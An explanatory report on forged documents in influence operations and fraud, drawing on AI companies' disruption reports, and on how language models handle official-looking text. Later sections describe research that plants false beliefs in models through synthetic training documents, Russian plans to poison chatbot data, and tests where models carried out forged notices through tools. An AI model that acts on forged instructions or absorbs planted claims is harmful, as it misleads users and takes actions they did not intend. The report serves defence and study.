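On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation it called Dark Clark, which was aimed at Latin America. The name comes from Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region but also got involved in domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

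The Social Research Center was a front organisation that looked independent but was secretly run by the people behind an influence operation. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many containing original research.

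The Russians had used ChatGPT to write reports that discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, and OpenAI concluded from this that they controlled the centre. Someone who only worked for the centre, or watched it from outside, would have had little reason to write such reports.

Honest local staff are useful to a front organisation because they write like local people and can sincerely vouch for their work if a journalist phones. A reader checking their articles for clumsy translation or AI-written text would have found little to object to.

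The operators also used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, and Antoniuk reports that some of this material circulated online. The best-described examples are a video and an audio recording, not documents. In March the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

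Another fake recording appeared in May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. The recording had the appeal of a leaked memo because it seemed to come from an insider and most listeners could not check it.

The centre's staff wrote much of the campaign's material themselves, and little of what it published seems to have come from a language model. The operators used ChatGPT to translate, edit, draft forgeries and scripts, and write reports for their superiors. OpenAI thought that Dark Clark and a separate Iranian operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Cheaper drafting would not have saved Dark Clark much, since it was also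 paying salaries. But ChatGPT did help make the fake leaks, so AI played a larger part in the forging than in the campaign as a whole.

OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first operation at that level it has reported disrupting. According to Johnson, few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two. The evidence for the rating includes fact-checks and official denials, including a denial from Ecuador's education minister, Gilda Alcívar.

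The scale treats a denial the same as an endorsement, because both can bring a hidden operation's work to a national audience. Jeremy Corbyn put Secondary Infektion's trade papers in Category Five by presenting them as true, whereas Alcívar was issuing a denial. The rating is therefore good evidence that Dark Clark got attention, but weak evidence that people believed it.

The operators' own claims are even weaker evidence. Lautman relays OpenAI's finding that some of their reports exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had no part in. They also asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could present as their own work, according to BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*. The KGB's Ankara station had the same incentive to impress its superiors. OpenAI's investigators were reading the same reports as the operators' bosses,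 so claims with outside support, such as a published article or a minister's statement, deserve the most weight.

These boasts also make it hard to tell who the operators were. They claimed credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier reporting had linked that story to Politology, a network with roots in the propaganda operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology, in which case their claim may be true, or were taking credit for others' work. By November, BlackSeaNews, relying on another outlet's retelling, was reporting that the researchers had found Politology responsible.

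Politology also operates in Africa. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated its activities in the Central African Republic. The investigators did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. That September, Anthropic included forged Central African Republic government papers among its cases of Claude misuse. A government with few ways to reach its citizens quickly may find it harder than Ecuador did to disown such papers.

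### Authority borrowed from scholars

Some operations try to appear credible by using the names of scholars instead of governments. About six weeks before the Dark Clark announcement, OpenAI described a Russian campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website, registered in February 2025, listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

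OpenAI's investigators reviewed 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. If those 36 were a random sample, the share of all such articles that were copied was probably between 82% and 98%. Some copies carried the wrong author's name. An article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, first published by Cambridge University Press, appeared under the name of a professor at another university. The site attributed an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

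Copying gave the institute text that experts had already written and checked, which a language model cannot guarantee. A reader could examine every paragraph of the article on Pakistan and find nothing wrong, and might then also trust the institute's "sovereignty index", which praised Russia and rated Western countries badly.

Using real names makes a deception easier to expose, because the people and organizations named can deny involvement. According to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Emailing one of the listed experts would have exposed the deception faster than studying the site's prose.

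Brandt, citing Meta, reports that the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic platforms. If that had worked, the institute could have cited research hosted on sites that scholars already trust. OpenAI found hints that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

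ChatGPT had a small part here too. The operators mostly used it to write social media posts promoting the website, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI found that its models had not written the website's articles. Some read like machine translation, and one still revealed its Russian origin by calling Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

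Most of the posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI considered the infrastructure more significant than the audience because the operators could have expanded it over time. That is a reasonable judgment about what the institute might have become, but Secondary Infektion ran for six years without ever building a reliable audience.

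### Orders sent to schools

A forger who wants an institution to act may not need to reach the public. On 21 May 2026, schools in Lima received emailed instructions from a fake education-office address. According to BlackSeaNews, the schools were to hold a 10- to 15-minute event honouring three Ukrainian political figures for an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". The date is also the UN's World Day for Cultural Diversity, which may have made the instructions seem less odd.

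The figures included Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Russian propaganda has long used Bandera to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state, and many Poles remember his movement for its massacres of Polish civilians. The Dark Clark operators reported to their superiors that some schools held the events and sent back photographs.

The operators then used the events to generate press coverage. On 2 July Mateusz Piskorski published an article in the Polish periodical *Myśl Polska* about an event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in Lima. According to Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026), he cited Peruvian press reports, described pupils being introduced to Bandera, Symon Petliura and Volodymyr Zelensky, and accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist view of history. OpenAI confirmed that articles appeared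 in Peruvian and Polish media, and Lautman adds that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

The fraud came to light about two months after the emails, when Ukraine's embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. The Polish article had appeared roughly three weeks earlier.

By the operators' account, the forged order led schools to hold real events, so a journalist checking the photographs could have confirmed that children were being taught about Bandera. The false claim was that Ukrainian diplomats were behind the events, and a journalist would have had to ask who had sent the order to catch it. Few readers of the articles are likely to have seen the forged email itself.

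Mass emailing suits this kind of forgery because the operators needed only a few schools to comply. If they write to 200 schools and each has an independent 2% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one holds an event is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Writing to many schools can also help the ministry. If each school has a 1% chance of querying the order, the ministry has an 87% chance of hearing from at least one, and it can then warn the rest. In Lima, either nobody queried the order or nobody acted quickly on the query.

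The schools' behaviour is easy to understand, because a 15-minute event may take less effort than getting an answer from a ministry, and schools receive many instructions they would not have thought of themselves. The West Point cadets who clicked on a link from an invented colonel were also following what looked like a routine order.

Operators used the same method in Ecuador but made a much more provocative request. El Telégrafo's *Alcívar denuncia una presunta campaña de manipulación política en escuelas* (2026) reports that emails impersonated the education ministry to spread political slogans in schools in Quito and Guayaquil. According to BlackSeaNews, the operators asked schools to hold a ceremony at which pupils would swear loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater.

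A video of children taking a political oath then spread on social media (Teleamazonas, *Ministra presenta denuncia por 'manipulación política' de niños en aulas de Ecuador*, 2026). The ministry denied authorising any loyalty oaths and said someone had sent schools a false email (Chanatasig Solórzano, *¿Estudiantes deben jurar lealtad a Daniel Noboa en Ecuador?*, 2026). Alcívar also took the matter to prosecutors.

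What happened in the classrooms is less clear. According to a picture caption in *Ministra de Educación presenta denuncia en la Fiscalía por manipulación política* (Moreira, 2026), the authorities considered the video false, but BlackSeaNews reports that some schools did carry out the instructions. The ministry's denial that it gave the order could be true even if the ceremony took place, but parents who know that their children took the oath may find it hard to believe.

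Ecuador's ministry responded while the video was still news, but the Lima emails went unexplained for two months. This is probably because a filmed oath to a sitting president and a foreign mercenary boss causes an immediate scandal, unlike a short talk on cultural diversity. If the operators wanted Ecuadorians to think that Noboa was building a personality cult, they needed that scandal, and a quick denial may have done them little harm.

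The Ecuadorian reports date from June, nearly four months before OpenAI's announcement. They are especially useful evidence because the journalists and officials were not relying on what the operators had told ChatGPT.

### Papers for platforms and fraud victims

A forger can also try to get a social media company to act. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a banned user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The tactics they described for silencing the Chinese government's critics included forging documents and impersonating US officials.

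One scheme was to send a platform forged papers from a US county court to force it to remove material. The operators reportedly did not carry it out, so it does not show that a platform would have been deceived. A careful reviewer could ask the court's clerk whether the case existed, but a forged order has to convince only one reviewer. If it works, the public sees only that a post is gone.

The other forged legal papers in OpenAI's February cases were aimed at individuals. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover money people had already lost to fraud. They invented at least six law firms, impersonated real attorneys and built a website imitating the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Anyone who clicked "file a complaint" there reached an impersonation account on Telegram.

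The scammers used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and fake attorney registration records. Even a genuine card wouldn't have proved that its holder could practise law, because the association is a voluntary body. A client could have checked that by searching the public register of attorneys kept by New York's court system.

The card was one part of a long deception. The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate their private messages, and sometimes asked it to write a reply in the style of a lawyer. They told victims that the International Criminal Court was supervising the work, although that court tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover stolen savings. They promised to charge nothing until the money was recovered, then demanded deposits and a 15% "service fee" in advance.

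OpenAI thought, based on the scammers' messages, that some victims might have lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms have issued public warnings. The card probably reached far fewer people than a typical influence operation does, but each person who saw it was already talking to the scammer and had a reason to hope it was real.

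### Posted straight to social media

The fake Burnham order sending veterans to Ukraine and the fake Mississippi advisory on bonfires did not need an editor, school or platform reviewer to accept them. The table compares these two documents with the school orders.

| Forgery | Origin | Known reach | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima school orders, May 2026 | Fake education-office emails from the Dark Clark operators | Some schools, according to the operators, then Peruvian and Polish media | Education ministry's warning after about two months |
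| Ecuadorian school orders, by June 2026 | Fake ministry emails, later linked to the same operation | Some schools, then a widely shared video | Education ministry's denial on 16 June, while the video was spreading |
| Burnham order, around September 2026 | Apparently a self-described satire account | Reposted without the satire label, audience unknown | A fact-check by Lead Stories |
| Mississippi advisory, around December 2026 | Unknown | Circulated on social media, audience unknown | State public safety department's warning in early December, after an unknown delay |

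Readers could test the Burnham letter's claim without examining the letter itself. If a British prime minister had really ordered veterans to a war, newspapers across the country would have reported it within hours, so the lack of coverage was strong evidence that the letter was fake. A real restriction on bonfires in Mississippi might get little coverage. Local forgeries are therefore harder for outsiders to dismiss, though the supposed author can disown them just as easily.

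The Mississippi Department of Public Safety was also able to warn people about four weeks before the false restrictions were due to start on 1 January 2027, so organisers who had already cancelled an event could still reinstate it. A denial the next morning, like the one for the fake Mississippi mask notice of 2020, comes too late to stop people from obeying a notice that demands action the same day.

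A forgery posted publicly has to attract attention to have any effect, and that attention is likely to alert the institution it names. An email to a school avoids this. The emailed Lima order lasted about two months, while the mask notice lasted a day. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and the comparison leaves out posted forgeries that nobody debunked. But the difference is unsurprising, since Peru's ministry couldn't disown an email it didn't know about.

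How far a post spreads depends heavily on who posts it, and the same is probably true of a forged memo. OpenAI found in February that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It thought the popularity of the accounts was an important reason.

### Real outlets and fake accounts

Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, argued similarly in 2024 that AI can increase the volume of material and improve translations but does not solve the main problem of distribution, which is getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible (in remarks carried by KQED). OpenAI's later cases suggest that material placed in real media reaches further than material posted from fake accounts.

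The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark both placed articles in online publications and posted comments, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

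If only 1% of that outlet's followers saw an article, it would reach 20,000 people, far more than most comments from an unknown account do. The outlet also lends the article its credibility, as the *Daily Mail* did for the Zinoviev letter.

This comparison calls for caution because follower counts don't measure readership, and Johnson notes that the placed stories often drew few comments or reactions too. The operators also put more work into the articles than into the comments, polishing long drafts and writing pitches to editors, so effort rather than the choice of outlet may explain some of the difference. Nobody outside the operation knows how many pitches editors rejected. If it took 2,000 pitches to place 100 articles, the method would be much less efficient than it looks from the published articles alone.

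The Breakout Scale also can't show whether media placement works better than fake accounts, because media placement is partly what it measures. An operation that gets into the mainstream media enters Category Four by definition, however few people read the article, while one that stays on fake accounts usually remains in the lower categories. OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign a four. Showing that media placement works better would require comparing how many people saw the material and, ideally, what they did afterwards.

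A claimed placement may also be false. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation known as Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, had since shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation's 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI saw no evidence that other people had reshared them or that the media had cited them.

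Forged documents placed in the media probably reach further, as the histories of FM 30-31B and the British trade papers also suggest. But the cases from AI companies provide less independent support for this than their number might imply.

### What company reports can establish

AI companies can see parts of a campaign that almost nobody else can. An operator who asks ChatGPT to edit a status report shows OpenAI the plan, the staffing and the claimed results. Journalists in Ecuador could report that someone had forged emails, but they could not see what the operators told their superiors about the campaign.

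However, a company sees only its own users. OpenAI found that its models had not written the Burke Institute's articles, but another company's model could have. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement described operations that used locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones, which no American company can monitor. When a company finds that AI produced little of a campaign's content, the true share may therefore be higher.

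Companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. OpenAI has reported many minor operations as well as Dark Clark, but readers cannot tell what it left out. Counts of published cases therefore cannot reliably show that front organisations, for example, are becoming more common. The companies may have become better at spotting them, or may find them more interesting to write about.

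Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read these reports. The conclusion that AI merely helped with old tactics suits a company that sells AI, as does the news that its investigators caught a major operation. This is a reason to look for outside support, which several of the cases have. Ecuador's ministry had reported the forged emails months earlier, and the scholars listed by the Burke Institute confirmed that they had nothing to do with it. Outsiders have also corrected the companies, as VIGINUM did over Stop News.

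Banning an account is less effective than exposing an operation. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the Chinese operators apparently launched it without the model. Russian operators were already using VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on their country. A week after OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, Brandt found that its website was still publishing.

Publishing the evidence lets other people act on it. Editors can recheck contributors they have never met, and scholars can ask to be removed from a list. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such findings regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. In the Burke Institute's case, OpenAI also shared information with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram that OpenAI could not remove.

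## How AI systems treat documents that look official

Forged documents can also mislead people who never see them, because many people now ask a chatbot about the news and read only its answer. A forgery can affect that answer through the model's training or through something the chatbot reads while answering.

Much of a model's training text comes from the web. If enough of it contains a false claim, the model may repeat that claim months later with no link to its source. A model also receives text along with a question when the chatbot runs a web search or the user uploads a file. Reading this text doesn't change the model's parameters.

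A single fake memo is more likely to fool a model through web search than through training. A search can find the memo soon after someone posts it, while a model that finished training before then cannot have learned from it. But the same search may also find a fact-check, whereas a claim learned in training can persist long after websites have corrected it.

### Training on false documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in language models to find out whether developers could use the technique for safety research. Their experiments also suggest what a mass of forged documents could do.

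For each false fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They then had another model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

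To measure what they call belief, the researchers checked whether the model treated the planted fact like something it had learned normally:

- **Use in other tasks.** A model trained to put the usual baking temperature for cakes at 450°F, instead of 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, or had a second model argue with it over four turns.
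- **Internal activity.** They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model.

Most of the planted false facts passed the first two tests, and ordinary probes classified them as true. The absurd ones did worse, and a stricter kind of probe could detect all but the most plausible ones. More time to reason made little difference, and larger models accepted the false facts at least as readily as smaller ones. When the researchers put a false fact in the model's instructions instead of its training, the model used it but often dropped it when challenged.

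These results matter for supposed leaks because a leak describes something nobody has published, so a model's training data will contain little that contradicts it. The same was true of the plausible facts in the experiment.

The researchers also tested warnings by putting a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the false parts. Both warnings weakened the absurd beliefs but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked directly, so it either didn't use that ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway. A likely reason is that training adjusts the model to predict the whole document, including everything below the warning. When a claim is absurd, the model also has plenty of knowledge that contradicts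 it.

Naming well-known institutions in the documents made no difference either. The important factors were whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. Borrowed authority therefore seems to help a forger little at this stage, although replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken some of the beliefs.

A forger would find this much harder than the researchers did. Planted documents made up half of the experiment's training set, whereas a forger's would be a tiny part of the web. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, the 40,000 documents, at about 500 tokens each, would make up 0.0002% of the training data. Small shares can still do damage, but the evidence comes from a different subject. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised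 the risk of medical harm. In the 10-trillion-token example, that share would be 100 million tokens, or 200,000 documents. The share needed to plant one political claim could be very different.

### Official wording at the time of reading

Official-sounding text seems to influence models more when they read a document than when they train on one. The best-known evidence is a medical study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the researchers gave 20 models health myths from Reddit, 300 short scenarios written by doctors, and real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation inserted. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one altered note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

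Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that language models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in hospital notes and 8.9% of those on Reddit. The average across all the material was about 32%.

The format may not account for the whole difference, because the claims were different too. Doctors invented the errors in the notes, while the Reddit myths were already in circulation, and the models' training data may have included rebuttals of them. Doctors also wrote the short scenarios, where the models accepted relatively few false claims.

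A better test keeps the claim the same and changes how it is presented. In one such test, the models accepted more false statements when told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when the models were told that many people supported the statements. This suggests that the models responded to authority in particular, not to any kind of endorsement.

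GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some small models accepted over 60%. The averages therefore depend on which models the researchers chose, and they don't show how a current chatbot would treat a forged government memo. It is also generally reasonable for a model to trust a hospital note more than a Reddit post, just as it is for people to trust a court's letterhead.

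### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) asked models to rate the credibility of text on a seven-point scale. Half the text was genuine information from public agencies, which the researchers had restated. The other half consisted of AI-generated narratives that another model had selected because they seemed credible and worth sharing.

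All three models rated the genuine text higher, but only slightly. The gap was 0.38 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-20B. The generated text scored above the middle of the scale on average.

Kanaan and colleagues caution that these are not failures to spot verified falsehoods. Two people checked 150 of the selected narratives and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false, so high ratings were often deserved. The gaps were much larger, between 2.09 and 2.43 points, in a separate test that used fact-checked false claims and credible news. The two collections differed in format and sources, so the comparison does not show that AI-generated text is harder to judge.

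The researchers then tested whether giving a notice a low rating stopped a model from acting on it. They wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each with a genuine counterpart. Some asked for passwords or payments, and others changed a schedule, location or procedure. A model first rated the notice, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages and making payments.

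The five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for a password or payment, but carried out 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, even though it rated them only 1.70 on average. The forged orders to schools in Lima also concerned routine matters.

The table shows how often each model acted on all the notices. The warning told it beforehand that it might see misinformation.

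| Model | False notices, no rating first | False notices, rating first | False notices, rating and warning | Genuine notices, rating first | Genuine notices, rating and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
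| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Asking the models for a rating made them more careful, so a test that always includes this request will make them look safer than they are in normal use.

These figures may also overstate the problem because the user had explicitly asked for the action. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. The researchers did not separate assistants that warned the user about the notice while carrying out the instruction from those that carried it out silently, although giving a warning is better behavior. The models also could not check whether, for example, a meeting had really moved.

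### What propagandists plan and what they achieve

Some propagandists now target chatbots. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reported for Bloomberg on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation. The files describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through imitation Wikipedias, media outlets and fake think tanks.

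Leaked files about forgers could also be forgeries, and most of these files carry no agency logo. European officials and researchers judged them genuine by their content and style, which a skilled forger could copy. Bloomberg found stronger evidence in historical internet records, which confirmed that the 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed. Almost all of the sites shared one Russian internet address, which also appears in the files. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes leaked agency documents that came from a communications platform that Kremlin and agency staff used.

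In a plan for Germany dated 15 January 2026, the agency reported 200,000 web pages and set a target of editing 100 articles a month. It also aimed to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The agency could not directly train other companies' models, so it presumably meant getting the articles into their training data or search results.

The German plan does not name its websites, so the page count is hard to check. Even if all 200,000 pages exist, they can affect training only if they repeat the same claims and a developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. The agency's Armenian proposal described a copy of Wikipedia with false material added to popular pages. If the German pages are similar, much of their text may be harmless.

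The Armenian project does not look like a success. Its proposal, dated 14 April, predicted 5,000 daily visitors within three months, but the election was less than two months away. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites the operators had registered in January, and the hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after the vote. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a target of false Russian stories, won decisively. Baker and Bengani report no measured effect on any chatbot.

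The agency claimed 86 million views for a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky's mother and two Dubai apartments. That figure counts only social media views, and the agency had reason to impress its sponsors. Drawing on hacked correspondence, Lyndell (2026) concluded in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* that the agency's team had so far had more failures than successes, though this judgement covered its work as a whole.

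There is better evidence that another Russian network, Pravda, has reached chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that NewsGuard found Pravda's false claims affected the answers of major chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes chatbots and Wikipedia pages citing the network's sites.

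A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, but the chatbot may have cited it to reject its claims. Results also depend on the questions asked. If only Pravda sites discuss a rumour, a search for that rumour will find little else, while someone asking a general question about the war may never see the rumour. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official quoted by Bloomberg, was more worried about smaller languages, where AI companies may have too few specialists to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

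### Warnings, cleaner data and checks on the issuer

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add and have the most evidence behind them. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced how often chatbots repeated invented medical details. In experiments by Kanaan and colleagues, a warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of five models.

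Warnings also stop models from doing some genuine tasks. Suppose Gemini-3.6-Flash handles 1,000 notices, of which 10 are false. At the rates in the table, a warning would prevent 10 × (0.29 − 0.07) = 2.2 harmful actions and block 990 × (0.89 − 0.48) ≈ 406 genuine ones, or about 185 for each harmful action prevented. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

Extra training can make a model more selective about which notices it acts on. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse false notices and carry out genuine ones. When the model rated each message before deciding whether to act, it acted on 27% of a set of real scams and false claims, down from 78%, and still completed 97% of genuine requests. Without the rating step, it acted on 71% of the scams and false claims, and the results varied a lot between training runs.

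*Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), a policy paper from the Polish research institute PISM, recommends outside audits of where training data comes from. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues support removing forged documents rather than only labelling them, at least when thousands of documents repeat the same plausible claim. The experiments do not show that a few fact-checks quoting a forged memo would do harm, especially since a fact-check also explains what is true.

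Chatbots could also check who issued a document, as professional fact-checkers do when they leave a page to look up its source. A chatbot asked about the fake Mississippi advisory would search the state's own websites and rank what it found there above a picture on social media. Digital signatures could make such checks more reliable. Kanaan and colleagues tested warnings and training, not this kind of ranking, so the case for it is indirect. It rests on their finding that models often lacked the one fact needed to settle the matter, which the supposed issuer usually has.

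Ranking by issuer would work badly for leaks, because it favours the institution's account even when a leak is genuine and the institution is hiding something. A chatbot that cannot find a leaked memo on an agency's website should therefore report the memo as unconfirmed, not fake.

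## How a forged document can be detected

Whether AI wrote a suspicious memo and whether the named body issued it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. The forged Niger uranium papers existed by 2002, long before language models could have helped write them, so a perfect AI detector would not have flagged them. In April 2026 South Africa's government published a genuine policy paper with references that AI had apparently invented, and the same detector would have flagged part of it.

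A checker compares the document's names, dates, numbers and layout with those in genuine documents from the named body to find out whether that body issued it. Watermarks and AI-text detectors only provide evidence about whether a model wrote or drew the document.

### Comparing a document with genuine ones

In July 2026 Nigeria's presidency disowned the "Presidential Foreign Intervention Promotion Council", a fake federal agency allegedly set up with a forged appointment letter. Temitope Ajayi, an aide to President Bola Tinubu, pointed out two mistakes in the letter, as Dada reported in *Presidency identifies forged letterhead error in fake agency scandal* (2026). The letterhead included a telephone number, which genuine State House letterheads do not have. The letter was also written in the name of the president's chief of staff, who does not issue such letters. The president makes an appointment,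 the chief of staff passes on the decision, and the Secretary to the Government of the Federation writes to the appointee.

Ajayi said that anybody who understood the system would know the letter was forged, but most people who might see such a letter do not understand the system. Many organisations print a phone number on their letterhead, so an ordinary reader would probably find one reassuring. Ajayi works for the presidency and had an interest in disowning the letter, but anyone with a few genuine State House letters can check his description of the letterhead.

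One odd feature rarely proves that a document is forged, because offices redesign their letterheads and staff make typing errors. The feature is stronger evidence if it never appears in other documents from the same office and period, so a checker needs several genuine examples for comparison, as the nuclear inspectors had for the Niger papers.

A reference number that doesn't fit a letter's date can also reveal a forgery. Suppose an office numbers its letters from 1 each January and sends about 10 every working day. A letter dated mid-June, about 115 working days into the year, should have a number near 1,150. If it is numbered 412, the number belongs around the end of February. An outsider who has seen a few of the office's other letters can spot the mismatch. If the number fits the date, only the office can tell whether it already belongs to another letter.

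A word-processor file or PDF often contains metadata, hidden information such as the file's creation date and the program that made it. A PDF of a 2019 order is suspicious if its metadata shows it was created last week, although scanning an old paper also produces a new date. Forgers can edit metadata, and a screenshot doesn't include the original file's metadata. Supposed leaks often reach the public as pictures, with little metadata to examine.

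### Turning checks into programs

An agency that handles thousands of documents can automate some of these checks. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write them. The researchers used data from the criminal police of the German state of Baden-Württemberg and a system that looks for forgeries among scanned passports, birth certificates and driving licences. Programmers wrote the system's existing rules by hand. One checks that a document's issue date is not in the future, and the most complicated one checks whether document numbers rise with the date of issue.

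The researchers further trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenCoder 8B, on the system's code, rules written by experts and 100,000 records of document properties. They described 20 new rules in words and had the models try to write each one five times. An attempt succeeded only if the resulting program's output exactly matched that of a correct rule. The test documents had artificial changes to details such as material or printing technique.

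Neither model wrote a working rule before the extra training. Afterwards, the best version of Llama succeeded in 26% of attempts at the simpler rules and 20% at the harder ones. Many failures came from the same fault in the lines that decide whether a rule applies to a document. When the researchers worked around that fault, the rates rose to 44% and 32%. With five attempts at each rule, the model got nine of the ten simpler rules and six of the ten harder ones right at least once.

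These rates are too low for a system that runs unsupervised. But an expert can read each rule before using it, so a failed attempt mostly wastes time. Larger models would probably do much better. The researchers used small ones because they had limited hardware and the police could not send sensitive documents to an outside company.

The experiment tested whether a model could write the rule it was asked for, not how many real forgeries the rules would catch. Someone still has to know which rules to ask for, and a model that has had no examples of State House letterheads is unlikely to suggest checking one for a phone number. Schmidberger and colleagues also stress that a genuine document can break a rule.

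### Mistakes that better models remove

Forgers can use language models to check their own work. This removes some kinds of mistake much more easily than others.

| Mistake | Will better models remove it? | What a checker needs to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy language | Largely, and they already have | A good command of the language |
| Wrong public name, title or date | Mostly, if the model searches the web | Public records from the right period |
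| Wrong typeface or letterhead | Mostly, if the forger has a genuine example | Genuine papers from the same office |
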